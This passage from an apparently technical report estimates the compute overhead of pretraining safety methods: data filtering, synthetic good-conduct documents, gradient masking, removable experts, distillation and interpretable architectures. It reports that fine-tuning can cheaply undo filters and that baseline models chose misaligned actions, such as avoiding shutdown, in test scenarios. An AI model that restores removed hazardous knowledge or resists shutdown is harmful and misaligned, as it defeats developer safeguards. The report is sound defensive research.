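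Outsiders have little to check these figures against. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that developers' model cards often omit how much data they filtered and how much compute this took. Developers also filter data for reasons other than safety. The filters in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) cover duplicates, sexual content and personal data. A model trained without safety measures would still need duplicates removed, so only the compute for the other two filters counts as safety overhead.

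### Harmless text that the filter removes

On a test set, O'Brien and colleagues' keyword list caught 98% of what it was meant to catch, but its precision was only 44%, so more than half of what it flagged was harmless. Their strongest filter used the list without the classifier and removed 8.4% of pretraining documents.

On the real corpus, precision was probably far lower. More than a third of the test documents belonged to the forget domain, but very little web text does. If the domain makes up a share t of the corpus, a filter with recall r and precision p removes a share

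t × r / p

At its 0.5 threshold, the classifier put 0.94% of pretraining documents in the forget domain. If t is 0.94%, removing 8.4% of documents implies a precision of about 11%, so roughly eight in nine of the removed documents were harmless. The classifier surely missed some relevant documents, so the true precision may be somewhat higher.

A larger classifier can reduce labelling errors. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, replacing a 224-million-parameter classifier with a one-billion-parameter one adds about 0.26% to training compute, which is worthwhile if it keeps several percent of the corpus from being discarded. Developers can also handle these errors by masking gradients so that knowledge collects in a removable part of the model.

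The lost text matters little to a developer with spare text to replace it. A developer who already uses every good document once can train a slightly larger model instead. Using 8.4% fewer tokens and 9.2% more parameters leaves training compute (6ND) unchanged, and the loss barely changes because the U-shaped curve of loss against model size is almost flat near the best size. In deployment, the larger model needs 9% more compute for every token it processes. This approach works less well for a developer with far more compute than text, who already trains a model larger than the best size and repeats the corpus several times.

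Developers can also repeat some text to make up for a small shortfall after filtering. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on slightly more than one full pass through the remaining text, to reach the same 550 billion tokens as the baseline. This is a fair test for a developer short of text, and the results on general subjects were reassuring.

| Filter in main pretraining | Filter in final stage | Biothreat questions | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
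|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 39.7% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Keywords | Keywords | 29.9% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Keywords | Keywords and classifier | 30.4% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords and classifier | 30.5% | 43.9% | 57.4% |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords | 31.0% | 43.2% | 56.2% |

The apparent gains come mostly from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, on which the baseline scored 47% and one filtered model scored 54%. That difference is more likely due to chance than to the removal of virology papers. Without LAMBADA, the filtered models' averages range from 0.8 points below the baseline's to 0.2 points above it. These results are consistent with an overhead of zero, but also with one of several percent.

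### Effects on neighbouring subjects

Filters remove text unevenly, and subjects close to the forget domain lose the most. This loss is the main drawback for a developer, since the slowdown in the forget domain itself is intended. In Rathi and Radford's largest model, the token filter slowed learning in medicine, the forget domain, 7,000-fold, while their document filter slowed it only about 30-fold. On multiple-choice tests, the token filter slightly reduced scores in biology and left other subjects unchanged.

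In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) repeated the medical experiment with models of 113 million to 1 billion parameters and measured how loss changed on the text they wanted to keep. A document filter that removed 20% of tokens lowered loss on general text by 0.02 to 0.03. A token filter that removed 15% to 20% of tokens raised it by 0.02 to 0.06. With the loss and exponent from the previous section's worked example, these changes would correspond to an overhead of −11% to −15% for the document filter and +12% to +39% for the token filter.

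Both ranges need adjusting before they can be used in a budget. The document filter's apparent saving comes from training all models for the same number of steps, which gave the filtered models a quarter more general text than the baseline. The estimate of the token filter's overhead is probably too high, because Glarou and Jaggi measured general loss on documents that the document filter keeps. Most of these documents contain a few medical tokens, which the token-filtered model is supposed to predict badly. If 3% of the tokens were medical and the loss on them rose by 1, that alone would add 0.03 to the average loss.

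Their results for biology are more informative. They measured the loss on correct answers to test questions, relative to the unfiltered model:

| Filter | Rise in loss, medicine | Rise in loss, biology |
|---|---|---|
| Document filter | 1.24 to 1.39 | 0.30 to 0.49 |
| Token filter | 2.39 to 3.04 | 0.61 to 1.01 |

Both filters did roughly a quarter to a third as much damage to biology as to medicine, and the token filter did more damage to both subjects. Rathi and Radford had found token filtering clearly more selective, but they compared losses on biology papers, and the two studies used different filter settings. For now, it seems safer to assume that a stronger filter of either kind will do more damage to the neighbouring subject.

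The damage can be much smaller when the forget domain has a clean boundary. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from amino-acid sequences instead of text. They needed no classifier, because public databases record which organism each protein comes from. For the widest filter, they also searched for similar non-viral sequences. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, all on about 315 billion tokens.

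Loss on non-viral proteins stayed within 0.008 of the unfiltered model's at every size, while the gap on viral proteins grew with model size. In the two largest models, filtering improved predictions of which parts of a non-viral protein touch when it folds, by 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points. At 650 million parameters, removing only proteins from viruses that infect humans, 0.11% of the data, raised viral loss by 0.10, and removing 42 times as many sequences raised it by only 0.16. Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once, and for equal numbers of steps, so these results can't rule out an overhead of a few percent. They suggest, however, that a narrow filter with good labels adds little overhead and achieves most of the effect of a much broader one.

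Results for image generators are similar. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that filtering pretraining data for safety caused no systematic loss of image quality, although later fine-tuning reduced the safety benefit.

### What the filter buys

A filter's low overhead matters only if the filter works. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text, over ten times as much as models with safeguards added after pretraining could resist. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt. Maiwald and colleagues calculate that an attacker who had the right text could reverse this filter for less than $100. Undoing their own protein filter took at most about $80 of processor time.

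A developer may also want to offer a second, unfiltered version to vetted users. Training it from scratch would double the compute, so Rathi and Radford suggest training the finished model on the removed text instead. In the largest protein model, restoring performance on viral proteins this way took at most 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, about 0.4% of the pretraining compute. At 650 million parameters, it also raised the loss on non-viral proteins by 0.01 to 0.03.

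Glarou and Jaggi used the documents the filter had removed to make filtering harder to undo. After every 50 ordinary updates, they made one update that raised the loss on medical text. If its batch is as large as an ordinary one, this adds 2% to training compute. At 1 billion parameters, an attacker then needed 2.1 million tokens of medical text to reach the unfiltered model's level, compared with 0.1 million after filtering alone. However, general loss was 0.03 to 0.06 higher than with filtering alone across the four model sizes. By the worked example, offsetting that increase would take at least 18% more compute, much more than the extra updates themselves use.

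### Adding text that shows good conduct

Filtering seems to work better for knowledge than for behaviour. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) studied small models trained on data without toxic and harmful text. It found, according to O'Brien and colleagues, that these models were sometimes easier to attack after safety fine-tuning than unfiltered ones. Maini, Goyal and colleagues suspected that a model has to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues tested some of these models and found no consistent gain in resistance to fine-tuning attacks. Their explanation is that a filter can remove the few documents that contain precise facts, but a tendency to be toxic or comply with harmful requests doesn't depend on any particular facts.

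Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether a model picks up its behaviour from descriptions of AI in its training data. They used several language models to write about 15 million documents, including news stories, research papers and science fiction. In each document an AI system faces a high-stakes choice, and it acts well in half of them and badly in the other half. Each half came to about 5.5 billion tokens, or 1% of the training data for a 6.9-billion-parameter model.

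They then gave the models scenarios with two possible actions, such as accepting or avoiding a shutdown. The baseline chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the model trained with the good examples chose it 9% of the time. On scenarios for which they had generated no matching documents, the rates were 40% and 6%. The difference persisted after later fine-tuning and preference training. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the baseline chose the misaligned action 34% of the time and the other model 9%.

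Tice and colleagues also tried a filter that removed most discussion of AI. It flagged 9.3% of the main pretraining data, which they replaced by repeating other text. Filtering lowered the share of misaligned choices only from 45% to 31%. Using the filter with the added documents worked about as well as using the added documents alone, so a developer could skip the filter and keep the text. All these tests are simple two-way choices, and provide little evidence of how a more capable model would behave over a long task.

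The compute for added text has two parts. If the new text amounts to a share s of the training tokens, training on it takes an extra s of the baseline's compute. Generating it with a model of M parameters takes 2M operations per token, or

s × M / 3N

of training compute. This is the classifier formula again, applied only to the new tokens. The largest open model that Tice and colleagues used as a writer had 32 billion parameters. At s = 1%, it would have taken about 1.5% of training compute to generate all the good examples, for a total of 2.5%. Prompts, hidden reasoning and discarded drafts would add to that. For a model with 100 billion active parameters and a writer of the same size, generation would take only about 0.3%.

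The main experiment added the documents to the ordinary text without removing any of it. A developer with a fixed token budget would have to replace 1% of its ordinary text with the documents. Training then takes no extra operations, but the model trains slightly less on everything else.

Adding good examples late in training gives much of the benefit with less compute. Tice and colleagues also tried adding about 500 million tokens of them only in the final tenth of pretraining, or only in an extra stage of 1 billion tokens afterwards. The other half of that stage was repeated ordinary text. After later training, the model with the extra stage chose the misaligned action 15% of the time, compared with 13% for the model that saw good examples throughout. The extra stage adds about 0.2% to training compute, and generating its 500 million new tokens adds about another 0.1%. Developers can also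 revise the documents without repeating pretraining, which they can't do with a filter applied from the start.

Loss of capability is the larger worry. On seven benchmarks, the baseline averaged 49%, the model with good examples throughout 45%, and the two late versions 47%. The drop for the model with good examples throughout comes mainly from two tests of simple science and physical common sense, where its scores fell by 11 points each. MMLU scores fell from 53% to 47% in both late versions, though Tice and colleagues describe scores on that test as largely consistent.

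Some of this drop may be noise, as the researchers had the resources for only one pretraining run per condition. They also note that the creators of the underlying web corpus had tuned it on several of these benchmarks, so almost any addition might lower the scores. The drop can't be converted into a compute overhead without baselines trained on less compute. If it's real, though, making up for it would probably take more compute than generating the text and training on it combined.

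O'Brien and colleagues tried to strengthen their filter by adding documents with false information about dangerous biology to the training data. This gave no clear improvement over filtering alone and often raised the model's score on the biothreat questions. The researchers suspect that the documents taught the model enough about the subject's style to guess better.

No one knows yet how the right amount of good text changes with scale, either. Tice and colleagues leave open whether a fixed quantity is enough. If 5 billion tokens were enough for any model, they would make up only 0.03% of a 15-trillion-token corpus. If the text has to stay at 1% of the corpus, that corpus would need 150 billion tokens of it.

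## Confining dangerous knowledge to removable parts of the model

Filters discard the text they flag and miss some dangerous text. Developers can instead train on all the text but control which parameters learn from the dangerous part, then delete those parameters before release. This adds hardly any operations to training, so nearly all of the overhead comes from the model learning less efficiently. The developer also ends up with two models, one from before the deletion and one from after.

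### Gradient routing

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed multiplying the gradients, the derivatives that determine each parameter's update, by a mask that depends on the text. Each piece of text updates the parts of the network where its mask is 1 as usual and doesn't update the parts where it is 0. The mask applies only to the backward pass, so the whole network still takes part in every prediction.

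The method adds new neurons to some layers before training. When the model trains on selected words in the forget domain (the topic to be removed), the method lowers the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers, so that the new neurons do most of the learning. After training, it deletes the new neurons and briefly fine-tunes the model to repair the damage. The main test used a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, with stories that mention trees or forests as the forget domain. Another test used a 700-million-parameter model.

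A developer who has labels for the dangerous text could delete it instead, so the method needs some advantage over filtering. Cloud and colleagues found one, which they call absorption. In a 303-million-parameter model, they confined the updates for predicting the word "California" to a single dimension of the model's internal state. After training, the words most closely aligned with that dimension included Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, although they had not confined the updates for those words. If dangerous text behaves the same way, the removable part will also absorb much of what the model learns from unlabelled dangerous examples.

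### Selective Gradient Masking

Shilov and colleagues call their version Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). A transformer is a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer, divided into heads, and a feed-forward layer of hidden units. In their Wikipedia experiment, they reserved one of 32 heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units in every block for biology, which comes to about 1.7% of the model's 254 million parameters. The model trained on 3.7 billion tokens, and each article's label came from Wikipedia's own topic classifier. The treatment of a piece of text depended on its label:

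| Text | Forward pass | Parameters it updates |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled biology | Whole network | Reserved part only |
| A random 10% of the other articles | Reserved part switched off | Everything else |
| The remaining 90%, treated as unlabelled | Whole network | All |

Switching off the reserved part for some articles trains the rest of the network to work without it. After training, the developer deletes the reserved part by setting its parameters to zero.

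SGTM differs from the original method mainly in where it applies the mask. Cloud and colleagues masked activations, the values one layer passes to the next. This distorts the training signal for earlier layers and still lets biology text change the matrices that produce each layer's output. SGTM calculates all gradients normally and sets the unwanted ones to zero just before the update. On Wikipedia, a model trained with the original method finished with about the same losses as a model trained on data filtered for biology had reached after 20% of its training, so a badly placed mask can multiply the compute a model needs.

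### Where the 5% penalty comes from

The computation that masking takes can't explain SGTM's penalty on general knowledge, although Shilov and colleagues say at one point that it does. They derived the penalty from the model's final loss, and setting gradients to zero takes almost no computation. The software could even save about 1% of training compute by not calculating the gradients it discards.

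Two losses explain the penalty better. The kept parameters learn nothing from the articles labelled as biology, which make up 3.7% of the tokens, and deletion then removes 1.7% of the parameters. Near the best model size, losing 1% of the text or 1% of the parameters has about the same effect as losing 1% of the compute, so the two losses together are equivalent to losing roughly 5% of the compute. The close match may be partly coincidence, since biology articles probably teach a model less about culture and history than other articles do. Still, it suggests that the penalty would be smaller for a forget domain that makes up less of the corpus.

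The paper gives this penalty as 5% in the main results and in an earlier part of the appendix on compute, but as 6% in the introduction and at the end of that appendix. These passages all describe the same comparison, and none explains the difference. One figure is more likely left over from an earlier draft than a measure of overhead, because the appendix calls both penalties. If one were an overhead, they could both be right, since a penalty of 5.4% rounds to 5% and the equivalent overhead of 5.7% rounds to 6%.

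### Does the bilingual experiment imply 25%?

Another remark in the paper seems to imply a much larger overhead, of 25%. In the experiment with English and Spanish stories, SGTM's final loss on English was about the same as the loss that a model trained with a 99% filter, which misses 1% of the Spanish text, had reached after 80% of its training. Comparisons with unfinished checkpoints usually underestimate the overhead.

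We can test this reading with the Wikipedia experiment. Shilov and colleagues looked for checkpoints of their filtered models with roughly the same general loss as the finished SGTM model. The model trained with only biology removed reached that loss after 8,500 of 9,689 steps, and the one with medicine, chemistry and earth science removed too reached it after 8,000. These checkpoints imply overheads of 14% and 21%. The scaling laws give 16% and 21% for the same comparisons, so estimating overhead from checkpoints works well here, probably because the learning rate had already fallen to less than a tenth of its peak.

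The 25% figure is therefore believable, but its baseline is a nearly perfect filter, whereas the baseline for the 5% figure is an ordinary unfiltered model. The paper gives no comparison with an unfiltered model for the bilingual stories, which are also an extreme case because about 60% of the tokens were Spanish. The filtered run skipped almost all of the Spanish, so SGTM used more than twice as much total compute to reach the same English loss.

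### Missed labels

SGTM's main advantage over filtering appears when some dangerous text is unlabeled. In the bilingual experiment, Shilov and colleagues hid the labels on part of the Spanish text. SGTM removed more of the model's knowledge of Spanish than filtering did at every rate of missed labels they tried, although filtering did at least as well when the labels were perfect.

Leakage is the amount of Spanish that would give an ordinary model the same loss on Spanish as the SGTM model after deletion, divided by the amount of unlabelled Spanish the SGTM model was trained on. To estimate it, the researchers trained ordinary models on all the English text plus varying amounts of Spanish and recorded each model's loss on Spanish. With 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, the SGTM model was trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens, but its loss after deletion matched that of an ordinary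 model trained on 965,000, so its leakage was about 0.7%. A filter's leakage is 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from everything the filter misses.

Leakage fell steadily as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. In the largest model, it stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish text unlabelled. The reserved part was the same size in every model, so a bigger reserved part does not explain the trend. The trend is encouraging, but the largest model was only eight times the size of the smallest, and two languages are much easier to separate than dangerous and harmless biology.

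On Wikipedia the boundary was less clean, since articles on medicine or chemistry often contain some biology:

| Method | Penalty, general knowledge | Penalty, neighbouring subjects | Penalty, biology | Biology tokens needed to relearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology filter | −10% | 7% | 95% | 85 million |
| Wider filter | −15% | 67% | 96% | 92 million |
| SGTM | 5% | 38% | 99% | 92 million |

SGTM removed the most biology knowledge and preserved more knowledge of neighbouring subjects than the wider filter did. The biology filter removed nearly as much biology knowledge as SGTM and did far less damage to those subjects, so a developer with good labels would probably choose the biology filter.

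The last column shows how much biology text, mixed half and half with other text, it took to bring each model back to the unfiltered model's biology loss. SGTM took 350 fine-tuning steps, 3.6% of the number used in pretraining. RMU, which scrambles a finished model's internal representations of the forget domain, took 50 steps and 13 million tokens. At first, SGTM lost some of its protection faster than the biology filter did, which suggests that SGTM removed part of the knowledge only superficially.

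### Two models from one run

Some customers, such as vaccine researchers, have good reason to use the dangerous knowledge. A developer who serves them an unfiltered model and everyone else a filtered one has to train two models. SGTM provides both versions in one training run. That run needs about 1.05 times the baseline's compute to match the baseline's general knowledge, which is 47% less compute than two full runs.

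That saving assumes the model performs well on biology before deletion, and in the standard setting it doesn't. It already had an 85% penalty on biology, because only the tiny reserved part had learned from the labelled articles. Shilov and colleagues cut this penalty to 30% by reserving 256 hidden units and letting biology text update the embeddings and some shared matrices. After deletion the penalty was 88%, so removal was weaker than with the biology filter. Eliminating a 30% penalty takes about 43% more compute, so matching the baseline on biology as well would take roughly 1.43 runs, which is still less than two but a much smaller saving.

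*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) introduces a related method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), designed to provide several versions of a model. GRAM adds a small feed-forward module to every block for each sensitive domain. Text from a domain always updates that domain's module but updates the shared parameters only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment). On ordinary text, GRAM sometimes switches on a random module so that the model performs well with or without it. The domains were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for a company's private code.

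One GRAM run produced five versions of a model, one with no module and four with one module each, which behaved much like five separately filtered models. The run used a fifth of the compute that the five filtered runs needed. The modules also work in combination, so four of them allow 16 versions. They add about 25% to the parameters of an 800-million-parameter model, although a version with one module uses only a fraction of the added parameters.

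Roland and colleagues report compute ratios, the fraction of its training the baseline needed to reach the same loss as the model being tested. On a set of children's stories, GRAM's ratio for general text was 0.94, an overhead of about 7%, compared with 0.96 for filtering. These ratios come from the learning curve of a single baseline run, so they may understate the overheads. The researchers kept GRAM's training compute about equal to the baseline's by narrowing the main feed-forward layers to offset the modules in the stories experiment, and by cutting the amount of training text in the main experiment.

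The fivefold saving depends on comparing GRAM with the most wasteful alternative. A developer can also train one filtered model and then fine-tune a small add-on (a LoRA adapter) for each domain, leaving the model unchanged. Roland and colleagues tested this with the same total compute as GRAM, and it matched filtering about as well as GRAM did from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM's advantage therefore lies less in saving compute than in handling unlabeled text. When half the text had no labels, the ratio on the forget domains was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with either filtering or adapters. GRAM's ratio on general text was slightly lower in that test, at 0.96 against 0.99 for filtering. Adapters also interfered with one another when several were active at once.

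All of this evidence comes from fairly small models and from stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. SGTM's largest model was too weak to give meaningful results on tests of weapons knowledge, so its results are based only on loss. Roland and colleagues trained only one model of each kind at 2 and 5 billion parameters, and they don't know whether later instruction training would preserve the separation. Shilov and colleagues also expect that a user could supply the missing information in a prompt, as with filtering.

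### Removable experts in an existing model

Both methods have to be in place when pretraining starts. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) instead introduce REX, which moves knowledge within an already trained mixture-of-experts model. In these models, a router sends each token to a few of many feed-forward networks, called experts. They tested REX on three open models, including Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion per token.

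REX finds the eight experts in each layer that the router favours most on hazardous text relative to ordinary text. It copies these experts and weakens the originals. In further training, hazardous text updates only the copies, and ordinary text updates only the original experts. Extra loss terms train the router to send the two kinds of text to different experts. The developer then deletes the copies and applies RMU to clean up any hazardous knowledge that remains.

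Relocating biology knowledge in the Qwen model took 273 million tokens, or about 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs at six operations per active parameter per token. If the original model trained on 10 trillion tokens, relocation adds about 0.003% to its training compute, and the cleanup brings the total increase to no more than about 0.01%. The settings differed between models and domains, so a developer should also expect some trial runs.

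The larger drawback is lost capability. Jin and colleagues report that deleting the experts changes the score on MMLU, the general exam benchmark, by less than 3 points. That figure leaves out the 2 points the model had already lost before the deletion. Compared with the original model, the score fell from 82.4% to 77.2%. Across the three models, ten biology and health subjects accounted for 57–75% of the drop. Removing cybersecurity knowledge from Google's Gemma 4 also lowered its score on mathematics word problems from 71% to 54%, though later fine-tuning restored most of the loss.

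Jin and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 250 million tokens of instruction data without life-science material. The table gives the Qwen model's scores on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons on which guessing scores 25%:

| Method | WMDP-Bio before fine-tuning | WMDP-Bio after | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% | 84.0% | 82.2% |
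| RMU cleanup only | 41.6% | 78.8% | 82.0% |
| REX, experts deleted before fine-tuning | 32.4% | 63.0% | 79.4% |
| REX, experts put back for fine-tuning, then deleted | 32.4% | 42.8% | 78.7% |

The last row is the paper's headline result, but it describes fine-tuning by a developer who still has the removable experts. Someone who downloads the public model doesn't have them, so the row above is a better guide to what would happen after release. In that row, the model regained about 60% of the lost score after fine-tuning on data that wasn't about biology. REX still resisted fine-tuning better than RMU alone. The result is also more relevant to current systems than SGTM's, because the model is far larger and the test concerns hazardous knowledge.

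### Unlearning followed by distillation

A developer can also remove knowledge from a finished model by training a new network to imitate it, which is called distillation. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, first showed why changing a model's outputs isn't enough to remove knowledge. They took a model that knew the domain to be removed and trained it to imitate one that had never seen that domain. It imitated the other model almost perfectly but relearned the domain quickly. A randomly initialised network trained on the same outputs learned the domain about as slowly as the model it imitated.

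One approach suppresses the dangerous knowledge with an ordinary unlearning method, then distils the result into a new network. To save compute, the new network can start as a damaged copy of the old one instead of from random weights. More damage makes the removal more robust, but the copy takes longer to repair. At the strongest setting, the approach matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data with 60–80% of the compute, and it needed labels for only about 0.01% of the pretraining data.

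Lee and colleagues measured that compute in training steps, which leaves out the old model's forward passes. These produce the outputs that the new model imitates, and they add 2N operations per token to the usual 6N for training. If each step covers as much text as a pretraining step, as in their arithmetic experiment, 60–80% of the pretraining steps comes to 80–107% of the pretraining operations. In their language experiment, the listed batches were smaller for distillation, which would lower the figure. The developer also keeps the original model for vetted users, so this is another way to get two models, using the compute of about 1.8 to 2.1 pretraining runs in total when the forget domain is small.

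A developer who already planned to distil a large model into a smaller one needs extra compute only for the unlearning, which took between 10 and 500 short steps in these experiments. The models had 100 million and 300 million parameters and were trained to forget either Korean text or multiplication and division. Lee and colleagues also tried a light version of the method on Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, using text equal to 0.015% of its pretraining corpus. This slowed the relearning of hazardous knowledge but lowered the MMLU score by nearly 5%, a trade-off similar to that of other unlearning methods. The researchers suspect that the distillation was too short. If so, a full repair would take considerably more compute.

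## Building models that are easier to interpret

Filters and removable parts deal with knowledge that a developer knows to look for. Mechanistic interpretability has the broader aim of finding out what a model has learned and why it behaves as it does, by studying its internal computation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field and explains that it matters for safety because a deceptive model could pass tests that look only at its behaviour.

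A developer can examine a finished model with separate tools, or build a model whose computation is easier to follow. Building such a model can take from a few percent more training compute to a thousand times as much, depending mostly on how much of the network becomes readable.

### Why ordinary networks are hard to read

A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers, called the hidden state, which every layer updates. In a large model, the list has several thousand entries. Each layer also contains neurons, which respond to patterns in the hidden state. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) point out in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that neurons become active in unpredictable patterns that don't match concepts people recognise. Researchers therefore can't understand a model simply by matching each neuron to one concept.

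The usual explanation is superposition. A feature is some property of the text, such as being inside a quotation, and a network seems to represent each feature as a direction in the space of hidden states. A space with 2,000 dimensions has room for only 2,000 directions at right angles to one another, but it has room for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. Only a few features are active at a time, so a network can represent far more features than it has dimensions without much interference. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of up to 34 million interpretable features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic.

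Undoing superposition takes compute because superposition is a form of compression. A network that gives every feature its own dimension must either be much wider or represent fewer features.

### Weight-sparse transformers

Each number in a transformer's weight matrices connects two internal quantities. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers in which almost all of these numbers are zero. A neuron with few connections can't spread a concept over hundreds of places, so training tends to produce neurons with simpler roles.

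Training starts with a dense model, in which any connection can be nonzero. After each update, the software keeps the weights with the largest magnitudes in every matrix and sets the rest to zero. The share it keeps shrinks over the first half of training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A zeroed weight still receives updates and is kept again if one of them makes it large enough.

Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, an algorithm removed as many components as it could while keeping the loss on the task at 0.15. The remaining components and their connections form the model's circuit for that task. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model with the same pretraining loss.

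The circuit for closing strings has just nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another records whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies that record to the end of the string. A second circuit estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a bracket signal over the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a long list would dilute this average and cause mistakes. Long lists did cause mistakes, both in this model and in dense models of similar ability.

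Each of these analyses took a researcher about a day, and the team had picked circuits that looked simple. They had not managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of comparable capability, according to Gao and colleagues' discussion of limitations. This range is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate. Matching a dense model trained with 10²⁵ FLOPs would take 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOPs. The researchers don't expect anyone to train a frontier model this way, and instead propose building interpretable models up to the level of GPT-3. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOPs to train, so a sparse model at that level would take 3 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁶.

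Training these models on more text is also a poor use of compute, because it lowers the loss but tends to make the circuits larger. Widening a model while holding the number of nonzero weights fixed makes it more capable and its circuits smaller, but each added weight uses compute even if it is zero.

### Which part of that cost is a hardware limit

Most of the arithmetic in these models is multiplication by zero. In the compute estimate C ≈ 6ND, N therefore has to include the zero parameters as long as the software stores and multiplies them. Counting only the nonzero parameters could make the estimate a thousand times too low.

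Skipping the zeros is hard because graphics processors get most of their speed from Tensor Cores, circuits that multiply large, regular blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100, Tensor Cores provide about 989 trillion operations per second and everything else about 60 trillion, according to the appendix by Gao and colleagues. The nonzero weights in a sparse model are scattered irregularly, so a block almost always contains some of them and the Tensor Cores can't skip it. The slower general-purpose circuits can work on individual weights, but the researchers found that using them was worthwhile only when fewer than 1% of weights were nonzero. Nvidia's chips do support one regular pattern, with at least two zeros in every group of four weights, but this can at most double the speed.

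A chip designed for sparse models wouldn't close the gap either. It would have to send each weight separately to the circuit that uses it, and the wiring would take up space that a dense chip uses for arithmetic. Gao and colleagues conclude that models with this kind of sparsity can never be as hardware-efficient as dense ones.

Other parts of the extra compute come from research problems that the researchers consider tractable. The largest is in the backward pass. Of the six operations per parameter per token in training, four multiply by the weights, and software that skipped zeros could avoid almost all of these. The other two calculate the update for each weight by multiplying two dense matrices. The current method needs the result even for zeroed weights, because it determines which of them become nonzero again. So skipping zeros can cut training operations by at most a factor of three,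 which would still leave a sparse model needing 30 to 300 times the compute of a dense one. The researchers suggest approximating the choice of weights, or spreading the calculation over many steps.

Running a finished sparse model requires no weight updates, so the possible speedup is larger than in training. A model with 1 in 1,000 weights nonzero needs a thousandth of the operations of a dense model, but runs them on circuits about a sixteenth as fast. It could therefore run up to 60 times faster if memory could supply data quickly enough.

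The optimiser also keeps running averages of the updates for every weight, and early attempts to discard most of these averages made training worse. Starting with a dense model takes a lot of compute, although some runs that became sparse within the first few steps finished with similar losses. Many neurons stop activating during training, which wastes the compute spent on them.

The method uses less compute if a developer leaves the main model dense and trains a sparse model beside it. Gao and colleagues connected the two at every layer with learned translations, called bridges, and trained the sparse model to match the dense one's computation. In two small tests, changing one understandable quantity in the sparse model shifted the dense model's answer in the expected direction. A developer could restrict the sparse model to a narrow set of texts, such as those involving deception. The main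 model would lose no performance, and the sparse model would be an auxiliary model with its own compute.

### Concept modules

Guide Labs, the company behind the language model Steerling-8B, leaves most of the transformer unchanged and makes its last step readable. In an ordinary transformer, the final hidden state h goes straight to the output layer, which gives every possible next token a score. The concept module of Madsen and colleagues first splits h into three parts:

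h = known concepts + unknown concepts + remainder

For the first part, a small network estimates how strongly each of 33,732 labelled concepts is present. The module multiplies each estimate by a learned list of numbers for that concept and adds the results. The second part works the same way with 101,196 unlabelled concepts, which the model learns without supervision. The remainder is whatever the first two parts miss. Because the output layer is linear, a developer can calculate exactly how much each concept raised or lowered a token's score, and can strengthen or suppress a concept directly.

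With the remainder included, the three parts always add up to h, so the output layer receives the same input as it would without the module. Training sometimes drops the remainder to discourage the model from relying on it. This design helps explain why the module needs little compute, but it also limits what a developer can learn, because the module breaks down only the final hidden state and doesn't show how the earlier layers produced it. In Steerling-8B, concepts, including unlabelled ones, accounted for about 88% of the size of the scores. Removing the remainder altogether would force everything through concepts, but it reduced accuracy in a test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense where guessing gives 25%, accuracy levelled off at about 31% instead of 36%.

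The module's extra operations per token of training are

12dn + 12dR + 6Rm

Here d is the model's width, n the number of known concepts and m the number of unknown ones. R is 256, the size of a compressed representation that keeps the table of unknown concepts small. The first term is by far the largest in big models, because the module scores every known concept for every token. At Steerling-8B's width of 4,096, the formula gives 1.8 billion operations per token, compared with about 54 billion for the rest of the model. Applying it to some of the other sizes gives these shares:

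| Model without the module | Module's share of all parameters | Extra operations per token |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million parameters | 89% | 191% |
| 200 million | 38% | 31% |
| 1.5 billion | 12% | 10% |
| 8 billion | 4% | 3.4% |

The share falls because the module grows in proportion to the model's width, while the rest of the model grows with the square of the width and with the number of layers. For a dense model with 100 billion parameters and a width of 10,000, the module would add about 0.7%.

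That projection keeps the list of concepts fixed at about 135,000, which may be too few for a more capable model. Scoring 34 million known concepts in the same way would take almost seven times as many operations as the 100-billion-parameter model. The compressed method that the module uses for unknown concepts would reduce this to about 9% of the model's operations, but those concepts have no labels.

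### Labels for a trillion tokens

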